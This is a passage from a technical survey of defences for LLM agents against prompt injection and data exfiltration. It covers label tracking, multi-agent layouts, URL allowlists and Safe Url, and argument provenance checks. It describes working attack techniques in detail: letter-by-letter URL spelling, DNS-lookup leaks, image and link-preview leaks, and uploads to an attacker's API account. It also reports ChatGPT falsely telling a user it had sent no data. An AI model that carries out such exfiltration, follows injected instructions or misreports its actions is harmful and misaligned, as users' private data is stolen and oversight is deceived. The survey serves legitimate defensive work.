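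Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent that reads every tool result directly, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. The paper says that almost all attacks on the basic agent succeeded, but it paired each user task with every injection in the same setting, which makes several hundred attempts, more than 152. Hiding text alone therefore prevented most of the attacks that worked on the basic agent. The remaining 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from revealing a hostile text and then continuing as usual.

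Without policy checks, a simpler defence did about as well as FIDES. It asked the model at the start to discard every tool the task did not need, and it let through 20 injections. Unlike that defence, FIDES also has labels to enforce. With the checks on, AgentDojo still counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and reduced the count to zero. The basic agent also had zero successful attacks with the checks on.

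The manual review removed three kinds of case from the totals. In the first, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful because the agent had requested a forbidden call, even though the policy had blocked it. In the second, the policy allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants. In the third, the attack changed only the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel. A total of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but an attacker could still show the user a false recommendation.

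The labelling also gave the defence an advantage. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it, so every attack began in text already labelled untrusted. This fairly tests whether the enforcement works, but not how well a developer would label a real mailbox without knowing where the attacks were.

Most of the cost was in unfinished tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

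| Setting | GPT-4o: basic, no checks | GPT-4o: basic, checks | GPT-4o: FIDES, checks | o1: basic, no checks | o1: basic, checks | o1: FIDES, checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
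| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

Label creep explains why the basic agent did worse once the checks were on. With GPT-4o, it went from completing nearly all the Slack tasks to a fifth of them, because after it read the first untrusted message, the checks blocked most of what it had to do next.

FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of a basic agent with checks on when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1. The paper's summary gives these differences as per cent. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES's rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

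In the travel setting, FIDES did worse than the basic agent with checks. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so reading the reviews directly did little harm and FIDES gained nothing from hiding them. GPT-4o also often mixed up the variables or made unnecessary calls.

With its policy checks off, FIDES completed 60.6 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o and 77.6 per cent with o1, averaged over the four settings. About 24 of the 34 points lost with GPT-4o therefore came from the model's difficulty with variables, and the rest came from the policies. With o1, the variables accounted for only about 6 lost points and the policies for about 17. A better model can reduce the losses from variables, but it can do little about tasks that the policies forbid.

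This is clearest in banking, where about 44 per cent of the tasks are data dependent and several ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment specified in the file. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended result. FIDES with o1 completed 56.2 per cent of the banking tasks, equal to the data-independent share. In Slack, it completed 54.3 per cent, against a data-independent share of 57.1 per cent. In the workspace and travel settings, where at least nine tasks in ten are data independent, a better model could still raise the completion rate considerably.

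That share is not a strict upper limit, because the model sometimes finished a task without the information it should have needed. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but the subject lines were hidden in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line. The policy allowed this because the context was still trusted.

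With o1 and checks on, the full system completed 61 per cent of the tasks. A version that could pass variables but had neither `inspect` nor a quarantined model completed 20 per cent, so hiding text was of limited use without some way to ask questions about it. Costa and colleagues did not test the strongest form of those questions, which uses constrained decoding to fix the format of the answers, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well fixed-format answers work in practice.

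### Tests with other models and applications

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES again with o3-mini and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025. They objected to comparing it with an unprotected agent, because many products ask a person to approve every consequential action. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval, compared with 35.5 per cent for the basic agent with label checks and 50.1 per cent for FIDES.

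They then told the main model about the labels and the policies, which FIDES does not do. Their agent, Prudentia, has to justify revealing a variable and list the calls it plans to make next. This raised the share to 59.1 per cent. FIDES had sometimes revealed text it did not need and then could no longer finish the task.

Hiding untrusted text can also help an agent complete its tasks under attack. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. They replaced everything written by the sites' users with variables and left the buttons and menus visible. Across four OpenAI models, injections diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, and never diverted Prudentia. With o4-mini on Reddit, Prudentia completed 63.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 36.1 per cent for the unprotected agent, which the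 injected text often distracted. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, neither of which requires reading what other people wrote.

This is much harder for applications that exist to process untrusted text. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, applied a modified FIDES to five applications that had completed all their harmless tasks without it. With it, a network monitor completed 90 per cent of those tasks, a trip planner 80 per cent and a personnel assistant 38.5 per cent, while an email responder and a hiring assistant completed none.

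The comparison served to promote a competing method, and Shukla and colleagues don't explain how they modified FIDES or what policies they gave it. The applications they describe ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models. The pattern is still plausible, because an email responder has to read a stranger's message and reply to it, and a policy that forbids sending from an untrusted context would block the reply.

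CaMeL also trades usefulness for security. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code to AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

The count of 152 successful injections is an outdated measure of the danger to an unprotected agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried a standard AgentDojo attack on two current models in the banking setting, and both resisted it in all 20 attempts without any defence. The test was small and used a well-known attack text, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who adapts. Still, the result means that a new evaluation would need stronger attacks to show what hiding and label checks add.

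### Dividing the work among several agents

Variables keep restricted text out of an agent's context. A developer can also divide a task among several agents, each with its own context, so that an agent that reads confidential personnel files does not restrict the agent that books meeting rooms. How well this works depends on what the agents send each other.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this with a simulator that contains no language model. Each simulated task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of earlier calls. The simulator distributes the calls among agents and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives or passes on anything with a sensitive label, keeps that label for the rest of the task.

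Gregory and colleagues measured the damage as the share of tool calls that ran with a sensitive label or introduced one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{sensitive tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

They also calculated how much of this each layout added by comparing it with an ideal network that links two agents directly if one needs the other's output and has no other links.

The simulations compared a mesh, in which every agent is linked to every other, with a ring, a hierarchy, a star and five random networks. Most of the tests used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. The comparison of layouts divided each task among five agents and used 10 million simulated runs per layout. With four sensitive calls in a task, the star added about 5 percentage points to the ideal share, the hierarchy 4, the ring 3 and the mesh none.

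The star does badly because every message goes through a central coordinator. If the personnel agent sends a result to the payroll agent, the coordinator picks up the sensitive label and attaches it to its next message, even if that message only concerns a meeting room. In a mesh, the personnel agent sends its result straight to the payroll agent, so no other agent picks up the label. A coordinator with several specialist agents is a natural way to organise such a system, so this problem matters in practice.

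Density, the number of links divided by the number possible, was most closely associated with the share of sensitive calls, with a Spearman correlation of −0.96. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that the denser of any two networks always had the lower share. Networks in which messages had to pass through more agents did worse, with a correlation of up to 0.87 between average path length and the share of sensitive calls. Both correlations are based on only nine networks, so their direction is more reliable than their exact values.

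Using more agents also reduced the spread, since each one held a smaller part of the task. But a security team has to monitor every link, and a mesh of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise. They calculate that one type would need 70 per cent fewer links than a mesh on average, before discarding networks that leave some agents unconnected. But the five-agent network of this type that they tested had a density of 0.7, or only 30 per cent fewer links than the mesh, so its good result is weak evidence for the larger saving.

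An easier measure is to give the sensitive tools to as few agents as possible, such as by letting a single banking agent handle all the financial records. This lowered the share of sensitive calls in every layout that Gregory and colleagues tested. The ideal network benefited most, so the gap between it and layouts such as the star widened. Labels still spread even in the ideal network, because some calls need sensitive results. The researchers conclude that layout alone is not enough and that such systems also need a safe way to release data.

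The simulator measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail. It counts every call that carries a sensitive label as a loss, even if a real policy would allow the call. It also assumes that agents divide the work without misunderstanding each other and that every message carries the sender's full label. In a real system, a developer could instead send a hidden variable or a Boolean through the coordinator. The coordinator in a star might then stay unrestricted, and the mesh would lose much of its advantage.

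## How is a network destination identified and checked?

The permitted-flow policy compares who may read the data with who will receive it. For an email, the application can take the recipients from the address line. For a web request, it has only a web address, which doesn't show who runs the server, who can read its logs or whose account will store the data.

The address also carries data. When a program requests `https://example.com/news?id=42`, it looks up where to find `example.com`, connects to that server and sends it the rest of the address. Websites commonly log these requests, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. If an agent adds a customer's phone number to the address, anyone who can read the log can see the number, even if the server returns only an error.

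Read-only web access can still leak data. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The mode allows requests that fetch something, such as GET, and blocks those that submit or delete something, such as POST. This prevents a prompt injection from submitting a form that needs a POST request, but a GET request still delivers whatever is in its address. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, makes this point about Anthropic's fetch tool, which can send only GET requests but still leaked personal details in a July 2026 demonstration.

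### Sinks without a visible message

A monitor has to cover every operation that can cause a request, including several that the user never sees.

| Sink | What makes the request | Where the data is |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a page | The agent's fetch tool or browser | The page's address |
| Web search | The search tool | The search terms |
| Image in an answer | The user's app, when it displays the answer | The image's address |
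| Image in a message | The recipient's app, when someone opens the message | The image's address |
| Link preview | The chat service, when the message arrives | The link's address |
| Image in a log | The developer's browser, when it displays a stored answer | The image's address |
| Redirect | The fetch tool or browser, after the first server's reply | The second address |
| Name lookup | The operating system, before it connects | The server's name |

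In several of these cases, software outside the agent makes the request. Chat services such as Slack and Telegram, for example, open links in messages to build previews. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this by default when used through Telegram, so data can leave without anyone clicking the link. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, a protection that Willison (2024) credits to the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

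Images in messages cause a similar problem. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a Microsoft agent whose messages could contain external images, which load when the user opens the message. The stolen text could be a OneDrive download link that needs no further login, so the attacker would also get the file.

PromptArmor also found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers loaded images from stored answers, which exposed data even when the developer's application blocked images. An application should therefore check or remove the addresses in a model's output before it stores or sends the text, because it can't control what other software does with them later.

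Name lookups are easier to miss. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the environment in which ChatGPT runs Python code blocked direct connections to the internet but still allowed lookups. The researchers could therefore send data out in the names being looked up, as in the SalesBleed attack on Salesforce. The user saw no warning, and when they asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and completed a fix on 20 February 2026. To prevent such leaks, a monitor has to check the name before the lookup, because the data has already left by the time a connection can be blocked.

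Data can leak without crossing the public internet. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported in September 2026 that an internal service connected the sandboxes of different ChatGPT customers, so data could pass from one account to another. OpenAI closed that path too.

### Blocklists and lists of permitted domains

A blocklist names the sites an agent may not contact. It is a poor defence against exfiltration because an attacker can register a new domain at any time. It suits sites that the developer already knows are sensitive, but someone has to think of each one. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that Anthropic's default blocklist covers banks and adult content but leaves out password managers, cloud consoles and healthcare portals.

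With an allowlist, the software blocks every domain that is not on a list of permitted ones. This stopped every attack in the test by Lan and colleagues, whose attacker used an unlisted domain. How much an allowlist permits depends on how the software interprets each entry. In Anthropic's tool for retrieving web pages, an entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com`, according to the *Web fetch tool* documentation. This is convenient when one organization owns both. But if a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, an entry for the company's domain admits all its customers, including an attacker who opens an account. The developer can narrow an entry to one subdomain or to a path such as `example.com/blog`.

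Anthropic also warns about letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Code that compares characters exactly will reject a look-alike domain that isn't on the allowlist, but a person might add the domain to the list by mistake. The filter and the program that makes the request may also convert unusual characters differently, so that the filter checks one site and the program contacts another.

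An allowlist works well for a coding agent that needs a few sites for installing packages, but less well for an assistant that researches topics on the open web. OpenAI argues that with such an assistant, a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings.

### Redirects

A server can respond to a request with another address, which browsers normally visit automatically. A check on the first address may therefore approve a site that only redirects the browser elsewhere.

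Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) found that an early ChatGPT check called url_safe always accepted links from bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward visitors to the listed sites, so any site in Bing's index could be reached through a link that url_safe accepted. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a similar problem on claude.com, where one kind of address forwarded visitors to any site without checking it. Google checks advertisements by hostname, so an advertisement could display the claude.com address and lead to a different site.

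The application should stop at each redirect and check the new address before connecting. If a monitor follows the redirects to find and check the final host, it has to make requests along the way, and each server receives the address sent to it. Data in those addresses may therefore reach the final host before the monitor has checked it. A copy of Claude Code's documentation on Mintlify describes part of this procedure. When a redirect leads to a different host, the fetch tool gives the new address to the model, which has to make a new request, and permission for one host does not extend to another.

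Some permitted services act as relays, fetching pages on a visitor's behalf, so the application never sees a second address to check. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists such relays among the ways image requests have leaked data from AI applications. Checking redirects can't catch a relay, so the developer has to remove it from the list of permitted services or check the addresses the agent passes to it.

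### Other accounts on a permitted service

Even without a redirect, a permitted domain is not the same as a permitted recipient. An allowlist tests only whether the host $h$ is on the list:

$$h \in \text{Allowed}$$

The permitted-flow policy also needs to know which account or page $a$ on that host will hold the data $d$, and who can read it there:

$$\text{Readers}(h, a) \subseteq \text{Readers}(d)$$

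Rehberger's blog post *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red, October 2025) showed that an attacker can receive stolen data through a permitted domain. By default, the sandbox in which Claude ran code could contact only a short list of domains, most of them for installing software. The list also included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. An injected instruction could make Claude upload the user's data to that API with the attacker's access key, which put the data in the attacker's account.

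Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report as out of scope within an hour, but said five days later that this had been an error. In January, Willison (2026) reported that PromptArmor had used the same method against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, which also had the API on its list.

Sites where users publish their own content raise the same issue. Anthropic and Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, both warn that allowing access to all of github.com may let an agent send data out. A useful check for GitHub has to identify the repository and who can read it.

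### Network proxies

Developers often enforce a domain list with a proxy, a program that passes on network traffic. Anthropic describes a design for Claude Code, its coding agent, in which commands run in a sandbox and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside it. The proxy compares each requested domain with the list and asks the user about new ones. The operating system blocks other connections, so the rule also covers any program that a command starts, including a script that opens its own connection, which a check inside the fetch tool would miss.

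The built-in proxy filters requests by hostname and, according to Anthropic, does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. It would therefore allow an upload to another customer's account on a permitted service. It may also miss domain fronting, in which the visible hostname is permitted but the encrypted request names a different site on the same hosting network. Docker considers this weakness inherent to proxies for encrypted web traffic.

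A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the full address and the account. Anthropic lets customers use their own proxy with their own rules, so an organization could check both. The proxy would then handle every password and access key in readable form, which would make it another valuable target for attackers.

A proxy also can't check traffic that bypasses it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands, but the list of permitted domains does not limit the built-in fetch tool, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar gap in Cowork, where web search and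 web fetch bypass the network controls.

### Addresses the model did not write

An application can also check where an address came from, without judging whether the site is trustworthy. In the simplest leak, the model writes private data into an address and then opens it. Allowing the model to open only addresses it received from elsewhere prevents this leak on any site.

According to Anthropic, its fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and it rejects any longer than 250 characters. As of June 2026, these addresses could come from the user's messages, the results of the application's own tools, or earlier searches and fetches. An address in a stranger's email could therefore qualify once a mail tool had returned the email. When the fetch tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) hoped for a stricter rule that accepted only addresses from the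 user.

ChatGPT had a similar rule in 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, it opened addresses exactly as it found them and refused to add anything to them. Radware got around this with an email that supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT then leaked private data by opening the addresses in the order that spelled it out. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, according to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT opened a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had provided it.

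In July 2026, Ayush Paul found the same weakness in Anthropic's rule. Links inside a fetched page counted as part of the conversation, so a website could offer Claude a new set of links after each choice. Paul's test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic had already found the problem internally and fixed it by no longer letting the tool open links from pages it has fetched. As a result, an agent reading an article can't follow its references unless it finds them some other way.

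### Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url requires stronger evidence about an address. OpenAI described the method on 28 January 2026, along with a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger discusses the paper in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red. He first reported leaks through images to OpenAI in early 2023. The company added the original url_safe check that December but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe.

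The current method has three steps:

1. An independent crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. Before an agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, the application looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent may continue. Otherwise, the application tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

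In March, OpenAI added that the application either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information that would be sent and requires them to confirm. OpenAI applies this mechanism to navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and navigation in its Deep Research agent. As Rehberger understands it, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

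Prior publication is useful evidence because the crawler that builds the index has no access to the private data in a conversation. The index would contain the same addresses if that data were different, so an address in it can't contain anything that the agent has just copied from the conversation. The application therefore doesn't have to recognise the secret or trace it through the model. Splitting a secret into pieces doesn't help the attacker, since adding even a short piece to an address normally creates one that isn't in the index.

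The match has to be exact, because if the application ignored the end of an address, an agent could put data there. Requiring an exact match will also stop some harmless requests, such as those for a page that went online a minute ago or a document on a company's internal site.

An address in the index can still contain somebody's private data. *The Silent Spill* (2026) deals with such leaks of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses. Opening one of these addresses does not disclose the data for the first time, so OpenAI's inference mostly holds. OpenAI claims only that a public address is much less likely to contain the user's data, and that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The page at that address may still contain false information or a prompt injection.

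Rehberger also warns that developers have to remember to use the check wherever their product loads an address. OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps at one time lacked the earlier version of the check.

### Information in the choice of address

The index shows that an address existed independently of the conversation, but the agent's choice of that address can still depend on private data. This dependence is an implicit flow. For example, an attacker who wants to know which country a user lives in can publish 200 pages, one for each country, and wait for the crawler to record them. If an injection then makes the agent open the page for the user's country, the address passes the check and the attacker learns the country from the request.

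Rehberger described the letter-by-letter version of this attack in 2023, and he says OpenAI's paper acknowledges it. He points out that a larger blog probably already has enough indexed pages to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could also assign pages to thousands of words.

As with fixed-format answers, $k$ requests, each to one of $N$ addresses, can carry at most $k \log_2 N$ bits. Because this maximum grows with $k$, the number of requests should also be limited. The table compares the maximum leak when the model may write its own addresses with the maximum when it can only choose from the $N$ addresses. The first row assumes Anthropic's limit of 250 characters, of which about 220 are free to carry 6 bits each.

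| What the agent may do | One request | Five requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write any address | 1,320 bits | 6,600 bits |
| Choose from 4,096 addresses | 12 bits | 60 bits |
| Choose from 37 addresses | 5.2 bits | 26 bits |

The random password in the earlier example held 72 bits. If the model can write its own addresses, a single fetch can carry the whole password many times over, so limiting the number of fetches does little to reduce the leak. If the model can only choose from 4,096 addresses, each fetch reveals at most 12 bits. A limit of five fetches then caps the leak at 60 bits, although the attacker could guess the rest. Anthropic's fetch tool has an optional limit of this kind, with no default value. The limit applies to a single API request, so a developer who wants to cap the leak over a whole conversation needs a separate counter.

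Rehberger also proposes that an agent should not contact the same address twice in a session. The application could refuse the second visit or return a saved copy of the page. This would disrupt a simple scheme for spelling out words, because many words repeat a letter. It hardly changes the theoretical maximum, though. Nine visits to 37 addresses can carry 47 bits with repeats and

$$\log_2 \frac{37!}{28!} \approx 45 \text{ bits}$$

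without them. If the requests also arrive in an unpredictable order, the attacker learns only which nine pages the agent opened, and the maximum falls to 27 bits. Anthropic's tool already saves pages to improve performance, so it may block some repeat visits, but Anthropic doesn't present this as a security measure and says it may change.

### Limits on sites in Chrome

A browser agent can send data without putting it in a web address, for instance by typing it into a form. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) therefore describes limits on both reading and acting. Chrome's design keeps two sets of origins (roughly, websites) for each session. The agent may read from origins in the first set, and may read, click and type on those in the second. For example, an agent buying ingredients for a recipe could read the recipe site but fill a basket only at the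 supermarket's site.

When the agent proposes a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. This function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If part of a page, such as an advertisement, comes from an origin outside the sets, the browser can withhold it from the model. Chrome also has a fixed rule that any address the model writes must be a known public one, much as in Safe Url.

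Together the sets limit where data can go, but they are coarser than a list of readers for each piece of data. If the user's webmail is readable and a public forum is writable, the sets alone allow text from an email to go to the forum. The relevance decision can also be wrong, because a model makes it. Parker says that Chrome's first version tracked only the writable set.

Tests from early 2026 suggest that browser agents still relied heavily on the model to keep data from crossing between sites. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington got ChatGPT Atlas to carry data from one site to another. They did not demonstrate the full attack on Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet, but found that those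 agents also met the conditions for it if a prompt injection succeeded. They could not always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or declined because of its training.

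## Who chose the recipient, file or address in a tool call?

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's manager. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. If the whole call has only one label, it is labeled untrusted whether the page supplied just the body or the recipient as well. Blocking untrusted calls would then prevent the task, while allowing them would let a hostile page redirect the email.

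*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for checking each argument of a call separately. To do that, the application needs argument-level provenance, a record of where each value in a proposed call came from.

### Arguments that carry authority

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an argument "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change whom the call reaches, which resource it touches or whose authority it uses. In the four tools the paper tests, the authority-bearing arguments are the recipient and attachment of an email, the participants in a calendar event, the path of a file and the address of a database server. The subject and body of an email and the contents of a file only carry what the agent sends or stores.

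Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, sorts arguments into six roles. Targets are destinations such as recipients and web addresses, commands are things a computer will execute, and credentials are passwords and keys. Content is text to be delivered, a selector picks out an object, and a control changes how the tool behaves. Each role has a minimum level of trust and may also exclude particular sources. Before a call runs, PACT checks every argument value $v_i$:

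$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{O}(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset$$

Here $\tau(v_i)$ is the trust level of the value, $\mathcal{O}(v_i)$ is the set of sources that contributed to it, and $F_i$ is the set of sources the role excludes. When the agent combines values, PACT joins their records much as FIDES joins labels. In the email task, the body may have a web page's trust level, but the recipient needs at least the user's. An address from the page fails the first test even if it looks harmless.

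Fan and colleagues first tested PACT with the correct roles and origins supplied, and it made the right decision in all 17 scenarios. Their reimplementations of FIDES and CaMeL were right in 9 and 11, respectively. Their comparison treats FIDES as a check on whole calls, although the published design can label arguments individually. The result is therefore stronger evidence for checking arguments separately than for preferring PACT to FIDES. In another controlled test, removing the roles cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100 to 40 per cent without making the agent safer.

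On AgentDojo, PACT had to work out the roles and origins itself. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the agent completed 46.4 per cent of the harmless tasks under PACT, 30.9 per cent under CaMeL and 59.8 per cent with no defence. PACT stopped all 27 attacks, but the undefended agent resisted 24 of them, so the test is more informative about usefulness than about security.

### Tracing a value to its source

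The application can't rely on the model's account of where a recipient came from, because an injection may have made that account false. A monitor outside the model can keep copies of the user's request and every tool result, and search them for the recipient. This search works better for recipients than for prose, because an email address or account number must reach the tool unchanged for the call to work.

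Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, first converts the value in a tool call to a standard form by removing invisible characters, decoding web addresses and replacing look-alike letters. It then searches for the value in the request and the documents, and uses a similarity measure if it finds no exact match. It assigns the value one of five origins: the user, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture or unknown. For a list of meeting participants, IntentFlow traces each participant separately and gives the whole list the least trusted origin it finds.

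Other monitors store these connections in a graph. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws an arrow from each source to the call it fed, labeled with the argument's name. If it cannot match a source to anything in the record, it treats the value as attacker-controlled. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value, and treats two or more as a sign that someone is trying to hide where the value came from.

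Before checking a tool call's arguments, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a copy that the agent can't alter, so the agent can't have one recipient checked and then send to another. PACE looks up each copied value among the values it has already recorded. If it finds a match, it connects the new call to that value's whole history. Otherwise, it creates a new entry for the value.

Some correct values match nothing, for example when the model has converted "next Friday" into a date. A developer might ask another language model to judge such cases, but *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that these judges tend to accept a value that is stated in their input and reject one that isn't. They did no better than chance when the source of a correct value was hidden and a wrong value was visible. Increasing a judge from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters didn't remove the problem.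 This is a serious weakness in a security check, because an attacker who can write to the context can state any value there.

### Permissions compiled from the user's request

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use a judge only where fixed rules run out, and give it provenance that ordinary code has computed. A language model first reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but nothing from an untrusted source. From these it writes a set of permissions. Each names a tool and a number of uses, and binds every argument in one of three ways:

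- The value must be exactly the one in the user's request or a trusted record.
- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a named tool.
- The agent may choose the value freely.

If the user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars to a company called BillPay, the permission covers one payment of that amount to that recipient. Ordinary code rejects an injected request to pay someone else, as well as a second payment to BillPay. When a call has no matching permission, the judge receives the proposed call and the computed origin of its values (user, tool or model), and may approve a new permission. This helps when the first model left out a legitimate step, such as searching a cloud drive for a file the user wants to attach.

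ToolFence's strongest evidence for tracking arguments is a test with the argument bindings removed. On ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's memory, 5.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against the full system with Llama 3.3 70B. Without the bindings, 24.0 per cent succeeded, and the agent completed hardly any more tasks. When a judge reviewed every call instead, 7.0 per cent succeeded, and about three times as many judge calls were needed.

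ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, whose attacks spread their instructions over many records and take effect only after several legitimate steps. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 76.3 to 29.4 per cent. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that such an attack can make a malicious step look necessary, so the judge approves an overly broad permission.

PACE also compiles permissions from the user's request, and text written by the model can't add to them. A second check searches the provenance graph for any path from untrusted or private data to an unsafe effect and tries to cut it. Li, Wang and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three recent models, including gpt-5.6-luna. It had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in another 14. They also ran an automated search for new attacks on 30 targets the user had not authorized.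 The search succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, but with so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence for the provenance graph than the system's name suggests. In a separate test of PACE's components on 1,167 cases, the graph check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut task completion from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent. The permission check alone also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6 per cent. The version in the main tests can therefore run a call that the graph check blocks, if the permission check accepts it. The proof that PACE cuts every recorded path applies to a stricter version, which Li, Wang and colleagues did not evaluate.

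*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) turns each permission into a signed token. Before a tool call runs, a policy engine checks it against rules written for the application and issues a token for that agent, session, action and resource. A gateway in front of the tool rejects any call without a valid token. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session but cannot increase its budget or lifetime.

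AgentCap's rules use `bound_params` to list the arguments that need a trusted origin. For a payment, this is the recipient. AgentCap rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, but accepts one that also appears in the user's request. The token's listed contents do not include the recipient, so the protection depends on the trusted software between the agent and the gateway sending exactly the arguments that the policy engine checked.

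With AgentCap, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4, but 5.09 per cent still succeeded on GPT-4o. Some of the successful attacks only aimed to change the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the rules did not list, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules for each application by hand and finalised them before the tests, so a careful developer could leave similar gaps.

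### Values that reappear in the history

A monitor that checks only the latest source of a value can miss where the value originated. Suppose a hostile email asks the agent to send a report to an outside address, and the agent saves that address in the user's contacts. When the agent later looks up the contact, the monitor treats the user's address book as the source of the address. In PACT's controlled tests, ignoring earlier steps lowered the share of attacks stopped from 100 to 80 per cent.

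*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, whose No-History-Promotion rule forbids this. A separate model call reads each tool result and records any action proposed in it, including the tool, argument and value. It records an address that appears in a request to forward a report, but not the same address listed as contact information. SARA also keeps a history of the successful calls it allowed, because an agent often needs a file or order number that the user could not have known in advance.

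Once a tool result contains a proposed action, SARA reviews every later call with real side effects. It marks each argument as supported by the user's request, supported by the history, a safe default or unsupported. Under the No-History-Promotion rule, a value that first appeared in a proposed action can't gain support by reappearing in the history. In the contacts example, the outside address stays unsupported unless the user's request supports it.

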